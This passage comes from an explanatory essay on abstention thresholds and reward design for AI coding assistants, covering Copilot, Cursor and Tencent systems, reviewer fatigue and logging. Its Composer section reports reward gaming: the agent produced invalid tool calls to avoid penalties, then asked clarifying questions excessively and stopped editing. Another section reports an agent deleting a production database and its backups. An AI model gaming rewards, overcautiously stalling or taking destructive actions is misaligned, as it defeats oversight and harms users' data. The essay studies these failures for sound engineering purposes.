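| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 29% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect, though it should have made the model abstain on almost everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect, but still less than it should have, since no answer could earn more than 1 point. The model seems to respond to the mention of a generous reward for abstaining without working out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues found little difference between describing a penalty and describing a reward, but their comparison was small. Their suggested wording also states the resulting threshold, which may be easier to follow than three payoffs.

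Simply telling a model that it may say "I don't know" has even less predictable effects. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and the small open model Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

These experiments cover only short factual questions with one correct answer. For code, Kalai and colleagues show how SWE-bench is scored, but not how agents would behave if the scoring changed. The current scoring would encourage the bias towards acting reported in FixedBench, but nobody has shown that it causes that bias. A stated penalty may also be harder to use for code. A 500-line patch can contain one doubtful assumption about a payment unit, and the agent can't tell from a single penalty for the whole patch which line to ask about.

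A developer who writes "a mistake here would cost a hundred times what you save" shouldn't assume that the agent will become a hundred times more careful. A specific instruction, such as "ask before choosing a currency unit", is probably safer.

### Copilot's filter

The makers of completion tools can build the threshold into the software, so the tools don't depend on the model understanding a stated payoff. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension for VS Code and described the results in *copilot internals*. Before asking the model for a suggestion, the extension calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request.

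This saves computation, but the filter scores only whether it's a good moment for a suggestion and can't account for the suggestion's quality. A closing bracket before the cursor lowered the score and an opening one raised it, presumably because a programmer who has just opened a bracket has more left to type. The filter didn't seem to apply to a separate panel that programmers opened to ask for several suggestions. This fits Horvitz's point about unwanted interruptions, since someone who has asked for suggestions won't mind seeing them.

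Nobody outside GitHub knows what the score was meant to predict. Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance. If so, a 15% threshold implies that the loss from a rejected suggestion is about 18% of the gain from an accepted one.

Mozannar and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. The first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the existing code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If that estimate is decisive, the system acts on it without generating anything. Otherwise it generates a suggestion, and a second model determines whether to show it. Using the suggestion as input improves prediction considerably, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the second model compared with 0.63 for the first.

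The version that hides a quarter of suggestions avoids generating about half of the ones it hides. A stricter version hides 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers would have rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stricter version would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their own figures give about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter would hide 52.9, including 4.6 that programmers accepted, which leaves 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 shown. It would therefore remove about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted.

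Better information about the programmer might reduce that loss. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about new code. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting whether they would accept a suggestion from 62% to 84%. An editor can't observe most of this activity, so some of the uncertainty about whether a suggestion will be accepted comes from not knowing what the programmer is doing, rather than from the code.

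GitHub added a minimal version of the method to Copilot after Mozannar and colleagues presented their early results. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* also announced "enhanced contextual filtering".

### Cursor Tab's rewards

Cursor wanted a model that would learn when to stay silent, without a separate filter. Its completion system, Tab, uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. With the illustrative rewards from earlier (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence), a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance is worth

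0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05,

so silence is better. At 40% the same sum gives 0.15, and at 25% it gives exactly zero.

The same method works for any threshold t. Rewarding an accepted suggestion with 1 − t and a rejected one with −t makes the average reward p − t, which is positive only when p is above t. For the payment code's 82% threshold, the rewards would be 0.18 and −0.82. Even with these rewards, p would be the chance that a suggestion is accepted, not the chance that it is correct.

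The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The training method needs feedback on suggestions from the current model, not an earlier one, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If these percentages are relative and programmers gave each model the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). GitHub reports similar changes for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the location and content of a programmer's next change.

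| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Apart from Copilot's April update, these changes mostly removed suggestions that programmers would have rejected. For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from Cursor's old model, they would have rejected 75. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead of 100, and programmers would still accept about 25 but reject only 54, which is a real improvement for them.

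GitHub got its model to suggest edits less often, partly by adding examples in which the right action was to make no edit and by tuning its thresholds. An earlier model, trained on pull requests, had the opposite problem. It tended to leave unfinished code alone and often did nothing, because pull requests contain finished changes and omit the steps that led to them. Some developers asked for fewer suggestions and others for more.

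### Choosing code that people accept

Acceptance is a poor reward for choosing what to suggest, even if it is useful for deciding when to make a suggestion. An assistant with a good ten-line suggestion can improve the chance of acceptance by showing only the first line, because one line is less likely to contain a mistake than ten.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model trained to predict acceptance. They took the correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and identified the fragment the model rated highest. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the highest-rated fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token.

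GitHub later ran into the same problem with real users. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts accepted characters that remain in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning went too far the other way and produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments.

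### Tencent's placeholders

Zhu and colleagues at Tencent trained their placeholder models to approximate the threshold 1 − C_PC/C_HC, where C_PC is the cost of filling a gap and C_HC is the cost of correcting a wrong guess.

The training examples came from users' edits. A suggestion that a user had kept unchanged became an example of ordinary completion. If the user had changed the suggestion, the two versions were compared and placeholders were put where they differed. This produced 5,000 ordinary examples and 10,000 with placeholders. Examples in which placeholders took up too much of the answer were discarded.

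The models first learned to imitate these examples, then practised with a reward. An exact match earns 1. Otherwise, the reward is the similarity between the model's text and the reference text, minus a penalty of

1 − 1/(1 + 0.1x),

where x is the number of wrong and missing characters. Characters replaced by a placeholder count as missing, which discourages the model from leaving gaps everywhere.

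Suppose the reference is a finished line of 50 characters, and the model is unsure about five of them. A correct guess scores 1, and a guess that gets all five wrong scores 0.40 (a similarity of 0.90 minus a penalty of 0.50). A placeholder scores about 0.60, because the penalty covers only the five missing characters. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above about 34%.

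That is close to the threshold implied by Tencent's usage data. In a test with 1.8 million interactions, users of the placeholder model spent an average of 2.3 seconds reading and editing each completion, compared with 3.3 seconds for a model without placeholders. They also made 37% fewer cursor movements and edits. Zhu and colleagues use these ratios as estimates of C_PC/C_HC, which gives a threshold of 31% to 38%. But the averages include completions that needed no correction, so they don't isolate the effort needed to fill one placeholder or fix one error.

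On a benchmark of 523 cases where annotators had agreed that a placeholder was appropriate, the training cut editing costs by 19% to 50%, depending on the model. Most of that may have little to do with placeholders. Zhu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on users' finished code with no placeholders at all:

| Training | Editing cost |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8 |
| Users' finished code, no placeholders | 39.3 |
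| Examples with placeholders | 37.7 |
| Examples with placeholders, then the reward | 36.4 |

Ordinary training on what users wanted accounts for 88% of the total improvement. Placeholders and the reward each add a little. The test with real users is better evidence that placeholders save effort, provided the model without them was trained on the same edits.

Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing every token below a fixed confidence with a placeholder, without special training. No cutoff reduced editing effort much. They take this as evidence that the threshold has to vary with context, but token probabilities are such a weak signal that a fixed cutoff would fail even if the ideal threshold never changed.

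The bigger problem for payment code is how Zhu and colleagues measure editing cost. Suppose the correct call is `charge(total * 100)`. The wrong version, `charge(total)`, is so similar that its editing cost is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving a gap after `total` has an editing cost of 0.21, so by this measure the mistake is slightly better than the gap. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that counting characters may not reflect how serious an error is.

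The shop's own figures give a very different threshold. If filling the gap takes the developer 3 minutes, the same as answering a question, and L is 47 minutes, the model should leave a gap unless it is about 95% sure.

### Why Composer stopped editing

Rewards can also make an agent abstain too much. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In a cycle that can take as little as five hours, Cursor collects real users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it.

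Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call (an agent's instruction to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

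Composer then began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, and Cursor says it wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But asking remained beneficial however often Composer did it, so the share of responses containing edits fell steeply.

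A zero reward for asking doesn't alone explain this. Cursor Tab's illustrative rewards also give zero for silence, yet the model should still make a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. For the incentive never to switch from asking to editing, editing must look worse even when the agent is nearly certain. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to "a particular quirk" of the reward function and don't explain it further.

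At least two kinds of reward would have this effect. The first deducts points for a bad edit but gives none for a good one, so g is zero and the threshold L/(L + g) is 100%. The second deducts nothing for a question and still gives the full reward for the edit the agent makes after the answer. The threshold for guessing over asking is 1 − q/(g + L), which is also 100% when q is zero. In the payment example, q was 3 minutes of the developer's time. If the reward doesn't count that time, the agent will always ask another question.

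Cursor caught the problem because it tracked how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward to stabilise that rate. Excessive questions are easy to detect because the edit rate falls and users notice the delay. But the edit rate would still look normal if an agent became slightly too willing to guess the payment unit.

### Rewards that arrive too early

Nearly all of these systems learn from what happens in the first seconds, minutes or hours. A programmer accepts or rejects a completion within seconds. The 2022 version of Copilot checked at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes whether accepted code was still there. Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But the shop may not discover until the end of the week that it is charging 80 cents for 80-euro orders.

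The payment example shows how much this matters. A correct guess saves 10 minutes, and developers catch 80% of wrong guesses at once, losing 10 minutes each time. Suppose the assistant learns only from that first reaction. The other 20% of wrong guesses then look like successes worth 10 minutes. At confidence p, the average reward appears to be

10p + (1 − p) × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10) = 10p − 6(1 − p),

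which is positive when p is above 37.5%. The correct threshold is 82%. At 60% confidence, the training data would show an average gain of 3.6 minutes per guess, while the shop actually lost 12.8.

Waiting longer before assigning the reward helps only partly. If the reward also included errors found after other code depends on them, the assistant would learn a threshold of about 62%. But the reward would still count the 5% of errors that reach customers as successes, and those errors cause most of the loss.

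Training on early reactions could also make the assistant's mistakes harder to notice, because it penalises wrong guesses that the developer catches and rewards those the developer misses. None of these companies reports such an effect, but their measurements of acceptance and early editing would not reveal it.

Acceptance is also becoming weaker evidence that somebody has checked the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. Some may review the code later, but their agents' commits no longer show that a person approved it.

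Merging a pull request usually involves more scrutiny than accepting a suggestion with a keystroke, but it still happens before most late errors appear. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and leaves open whether high acceptance leads to lasting quality.

### Rewarding code that lasts

Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around the model, not as a training reward. When Cursor tested the updated Composer, it also tracked whether edits persisted and found an improvement of 2.28%.

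GitHub goes a little further and says it optimises Copilot for accepted and retained characters, among other measures. But it says its reinforcement learning rewards code for being valid, relevant and helpful. It also plans to refine its rewards for passing builds and tests. Neither company describes rewarding a model for code that causes no faults later.

Retention depends heavily on how a company measures it. The 2022 Copilot extension counted a suggestion as "still in code" if, roughly, fewer than half of its words had changed. Suppose a programmer accepted a ten-word payment call and corrected the unit a minute later by adding `* 100`. That would change only two words, so Copilot would have recorded the wrong guess as a success.

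Over time, the code that survives longer can be less correct. Rahman and colleagues found that developers changed agent code no sooner than human code, but corrections made up a slightly larger share of the changes to agent code. This difference depends on the method, but a reward based only on survival would not reflect it. Such a reward would also penalize a correct checkout page that the shop replaced with a new design.

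Rewarding the absence of later faults would be closer to what the shop needs, but it is hard to combine with rapid training. Somebody has to trace each fault to the guess that caused it, which may be in a different file from the code that failed. The feedback also arrives after the model has been replaced. If an error takes two weeks to surface and Cursor releases a version every five hours, there will be up to 67 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues say that learning from an older version's behaviour is harder and makes it easier to reinforce a habit too much.

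A company could instead use faults discovered late to set the size of the penalty. If its records show that wrong guesses in payment code cause far larger losses than wrong guesses in text formatting, it can deduct more for every payment error it catches early, including those in tests with planted mistakes. The model would then get quick feedback that reflects later losses, as long as the errors caught early resemble the ones that escape.

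## Choosing a threshold when the cost of errors is disputed

A team has to set its assistant's abstention thresholds while the cost of late errors is still disputed. It can still choose sensibly, because the disputed cost ratio is only one of the numbers that determine the loss, and some decisions are the same at nearly every published ratio.

### From R to a threshold

The late-to-early cost ratio R is not the loss L. R compares one late error with one early error, while L is an average over all wrong guesses, including those that somebody catches at once. If a wrong guess costs c when caught early, and a share e escapes and costs R times as much, then

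L = c × (1 − e + eR).

In the payment example, c was 10 minutes, 20% of errors escaped, and the average loss from an escaped error was 195 minutes. So R is 19.5 and L is 47 minutes, as before. Here R has to include refunds and other damage, whereas most published ratios cover only repairs.

The table gives the threshold for guessing rather than staying silent, assuming that silence does no harm and that the harm from an early error equals the benefit of a correct guess.

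| Escape rate | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 55% | 86% |
| 40% | 58% | 72% | 98% |

An escape rate of 5% might describe a project with thorough tests. A rate of 40% is roughly what to expect if review is the only safeguard. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* reports that peer reviews catch a median of about 60% of defects, with results ranging from 31% to 93%.

Rearranging the formula gives L = c × (1 + e(R − 1)), so halving the escape rate e lowers the extra loss as much as halving R − 1. The team can lower e this week by writing tests, even though it can't settle the argument about R. If R is 100, cutting the escape rate from 40% to 5% raises the highest chance of error at which the assistant should guess from one in 42 to one in 7.

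The team doesn't have to pick a side either. L increases linearly with R, so the right value to use for R is the average of the plausible ratios, weighted by how likely each one seems. For someone who is 90% sure that R is 2 but allows a 10% chance that it is 100, that average is 11.8. The thresholds are then 61% and 84% for the two escape rates, compared with 51% and 58% using only the most likely ratio.

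### Average losses and median losses

The same reasoning applies to individual errors. L is an average, but the defect studies mostly report medians, sometimes with 90th percentiles, as Menzies and colleagues do. In the payment example, the median is 10 minutes and the 90th percentile is 60. If the errors that reach customers took ten times as long to deal with, L would rise from 47 minutes to 317, but the median and 90th percentile would stay the same.

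Losses in related fields have long tails. *RCVaR* (2023), which estimates the cost of cyberattacks from industry reports, found that a few companies had very high annual costs, so a median would be a particularly poor guide for changes that affect security. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that overruns follow a power law, and that in part of the tail the fitted curve has no finite average. The average of a growing sample therefore never settles, because a project with a large enough overrun to move it eventually appears. Project overruns aren't coding errors, and a small company's losses are limited. But if coding losses have even a milder version of this tail, a team that averages its first few dozen errors will usually get a figure that is too low.

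A team can roughly correct for disasters that haven't yet appeared in its records. If it has recorded n wrong guesses and none was a disaster, the true share of disasters could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such guesses, that is 1%. If a disaster would lose the team 6,000 minutes, this risk alone could add 60 minutes to L, enough to put the threshold at 86% when a correct guess saves 10 minutes. The team can add that amount until it has more records, or limit the worst loss directly, for example by having the payment code reject any charge that differs from the displayed price.

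### Sorting changes by what a team can see

Nobody can look up e and R for a particular line of code, but a team can observe things that affect them:

| What to look at | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Whether a test would fail if the guess were wrong | Escape rate |
| How many files, programs or outside users depend on the code | Cost of a late repair |
| Whether someone can undo the change, and how quickly | Cost of a late repair, and how long damage continues |
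| Contact with stored data, money or security | Size of the rarest losses |

Meta already sorts changes in roughly this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can go live without human review. One model scores how likely each change is to cause a production incident, and another reads the code. When an AI tool writes changes from a standard set of instructions, the safest 50% can qualify if Meta has put those instructions on an approved list, and the safest 20% otherwise. The instructions must also have led to no production incidents and few reversals in the previous 60 days. For code that people write, the default is the safest 5%. RADAR never approves code that falls under US financial reporting rules, whatever its score.

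RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. A system that picks out the safest changes should produce figures like these, so they don't show that skipping human review is harmless. Meta also relaxed a cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no sign of worse safety, but their published rates pool all 535,000 changes, so a reader can't tell whether changes made after Meta relaxed the cutoff did worse.

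### Four cases

The cases below use invented figures, in minutes. The assistant is 90% sure each time. A question takes 3 minutes of the developer's time, and the developer's answer is right 95% of the time. If the answer conflicts with the assistant's evidence, the assistant writes nothing. A check takes 1 minute and catches 80% of errors. If it finds one, the assistant writes nothing. The safeguards fail independently. Exceptions are noted under the case.

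| Change | Gain | Early error (c) | Escape rate | Best choice as R rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 10 | 2 | 5% | Guess up to about 106, then check |
| Internal helper | 10 | 10 | 20% | Guess up to about 2, check up to about 78, then ask |
| Public interface | 10 | 10 | 40% | Guess up to about 8, ask up to about 275, then decline |
| Database migration | 60 | 60 | 50% | Ask up to about 104, ask and check up to about 4,400, then decline |

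Suppose a developer wants a throwaway script to count last month's cancelled orders. The developer will see the result at once and can run a corrected version in two minutes, so the assistant should guess under almost any published value of R, provided the script only reads data. A throwaway script that deletes files should be treated like the migration, even if it is short.

Suppose the assistant is writing an internal helper function that rounds parcel weights for several other parts of the shop's code. It should run a check first for any R between about 2 and 78, a range that includes Boehm and Basili's 5 for small systems. The dispute over R matters little here because the check takes so little effort. Without the check, the assistant should guess if R is below about 14 and ask if it is above, and 14 is in the middle of the disputed range.

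**Public interface.** The shop is publishing an interface that lets other companies' programs place orders, and the assistant must decide whether prices are in euros or cents. Tests can confirm that the code does what the assistant intended, but not that partners expect the same unit, so we assume a check catches only 20% of errors.

At an R of 5, guessing gains 6.4 minutes and asking gains 5.4. At an R of 100, guessing loses 31.6 minutes and asking still gains 3.5. Asking when R is 5 therefore gives up one minute compared with guessing, while guessing when R is 100 gives up 35 compared with asking. A team that sees at least a 3% chance of the higher ratio should have the assistant ask. The shop could also label the interface as experimental for a month, so it could change the unit before many partners depend on it.

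In a database migration, the assistant has to convert years of stored order totals from euros to cents, but some rows may already be in cents. It can check first by running the conversion on a copy of the database and comparing totals, which takes 15 minutes and catches 95% of errors. With these figures, guessing is never the best choice.

The upper limit of 4,400 depends heavily on the assumption that the agent, the developer and the check fail independently. If the same misleading column name causes all three to fail in 1% of migrations, declining becomes the best choice at an R of about 110. If an early error wastes an hour, that is a late loss of about 110 hours, which is quite possible if a shop permanently loses its order history. The agent should therefore write the migration but decline to run it on the live database until somebody has made a backup and tested restoring it. After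 that, it should ask and check.

Recent accidents support this rule. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) describe how an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. PocketOS recovered the data only because its hosting provider had its own copies, which the agent couldn't reach. The shop's equivalent of the deleted backups would be a backup table beside the original.

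Kaya and colleagues also ran a set of scripted mistakes on four kinds of relational database. The vendors' minimum recommended backup setup could undo every loss of the protected rows, but the researchers tried recovery within seconds or minutes of each mistake. If the shop discovers a faulty conversion two weeks later, simply restoring the old backup would also erase two weeks of orders.

### When people stop reading the questions

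All of these calculations assume that the developer reads the question. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which it secretly replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked that command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

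Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. People who click quickly may also get through more requests, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. Still, 17% is a poor result for people who haven't had time to get tired.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or to meet a deadline.

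Reviewers may tire as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, and comments per review fell by 22% between their first and last reviews. The agents may have improved over that time, in which case approving more and commenting less would be reasonable. The study couldn't rule this out because it had no direct measure of code quality.

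But familiarity alone may not be the problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied computer reminders to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit, and it also fell with repeats for the same patient. Yet acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), developers' responses to 229 prompts from an assistant also stayed stable, though over only five days. Timing mattered more, as they dismissed 62% of the prompts that appeared just after they had declined an edit.

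People also seem to read some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Plans may be wrong more often, but a plan also gives the user something to disagree with, which a bare command often doesn't. The choice between euros and cents is more like a plan if the assistant explains what depends on it.

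The assistant should ask few questions, avoid repeats, and group them where it can. In a follow-up test by Li and colleagues, agents did better when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could keep asking while coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. An agent can also keep looking for the answer after asking. In the model by Wang and colleagues, it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it.

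### Four policies compared

Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests from the four cases: 60 scripts, 25 helpers, 10 interfaces and 5 migrations, with a tested backup for each migration. It is 90% sure every time, so with a single threshold it would either guess on every request or ask about every one. The table shows the total minutes gained.

| Policy | R = 5 | R = 100 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
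| One threshold below 90% (always guess) | 950 | −1,390 | 0 |
| One threshold above 90% (always ask) | 760 | 640 | 100 |
| A threshold for each class of change | 1,010 | 770 | 15 |
| Always guess, but cut every escape rate to 5% | 1,030 | 670 | 0 |

One fixed threshold is easy to explain, and a team can set it without classifying anything. The high threshold does tolerably well at either R, but only if developers keep reading the questions. If 100 questions tire the developer so much that only 85% of the answers are right, the high threshold's gain at an R of 100 falls from 640 minutes to 280.

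The best objection to a single threshold is that the right one depends on the costs of acting and asking. In a robot experiment, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculated that raising the cost of a question from 1 to 3 to 6 units lowered the threshold from 82% to 59% to 24%, and that at 10 units the robot should never ask. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same low confidence can call for different actions. A quick test could reveal a lot about untested code, but if the code has just failed that test, the agent should rewrite it.

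**A threshold for each class** gets most of the benefit with 15 questions, but the classes can be wrong. A function that looks like an internal helper may hold the shop's only conversion between euros and cents, and a rule based on file names would miss it. Splitting the records into classes also leaves little evidence for each. A class with 30 wrong guesses and no disasters could still have a disaster rate of 10%. Meta's 60-day record has the same weakness for rare incidents, although RADAR also requires a minimum number of completed changes.

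**A target error rate** needs no cost figures, and a team can guarantee it under the conditions described earlier. But it has the same problem as a fixed threshold. In the 100 requests above, a 10% target would allow guessing every time, and a 5% target would allow no guesses. The stronger objection, raised earlier, is that the average error rate can be low even when the rate on the riskiest changes is high.

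**Guessing freely behind strong tests and easy rollback** does best in the table when R is 5, though the table leaves out the cost of writing the tests. Experiments by Papamarkou and colleagues, which valued a correct solution at 100 units, support this approach where tests cost little. A conclusive test that costs 5 units is worth running on any code with more than a 5% chance of being right, and elaborate rules for choosing what to test add little. If the test costs 90 units, the code needs a 90% chance, and choosing carefully what to test becomes worthwhile.

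However, that policy depends on tests that can detect the mistake. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that code can pass a test suite and still behave wrongly. Rollback also can't recall an email or repair a partner's program. Someone also has to deal with everything the assistant produces. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of 203 developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within a day is falling as agents write more code.

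A mixture is probably the most sensible choice for a small team. The team can let the assistant guess freely where a test or a quick look would reveal the error, set a high threshold for interfaces, money and security, and require a backup before any change to stored data. Having only three classes also gives the team a better chance of collecting enough records to correct its mistakes.

### What to log

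For every decision, the software around the assistant should record the class of change, the confidence and how it was calculated, the model version, the threshold, and whether the assistant guessed, asked, checked or declined. It should also record which lines depended on the guess. The agent's own summary can't replace this record. In at least a fifth of the trials in which agents damaged a database, Kaya and colleagues got no usable report of the damage, usually because the agent had used up its allotted steps before writing one.

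If the team logs only the guesses the assistant makes, it can't tell whether the threshold is too high, because it never learns whether the withheld guesses would have been right. Before the assistant asks a question, it should record the answer it would have chosen, so that the team can check that answer against the developer's reply. When the assistant stays silent, the team can compare its hidden guess with what the developer eventually writes. In low-risk classes, the team can also occasionally let the assistant guess when its confidence is slightly below the threshold.

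For each error, the team needs to know who or what found it, how long after the guess it was found, how many minutes the repair took, and what other damage the error did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends recording the wrong patches that a check catches, the correct ones it lets through, the cases it can't resolve, and its cost. The team can calculate the escape rate from the wrong patches that the check misses, once somebody finds them.

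Connecting a later fix to an earlier guess is harder. Rahman and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to track code and what counts as a change. Line numbers shift, so the log should track the line itself when someone moves it or renames the file. Searching commit messages for words such as "fix" is an unreliable way to find fixes. On 618 commits, keyword rules had an agreement score of 0.38 with human labels, compared with about 0.7 for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

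Suppose after a few months, the log for internal helpers contains 20 wrong guesses. Tests or reviewers caught 16 early, and four escaped. The estimated escape rate is 20%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. If R is 5 and an early error costs as much as a correct guess saves, the threshold for guessing rather than staying silent could be from 55% to 73%. Some recent errors may also still be undiscovered, which would make the escape rate look too low. The team should leave the threshold near the top of that range, plant a few known mistakes to see how many its tests catch, and lower the threshold only if the results justify it.
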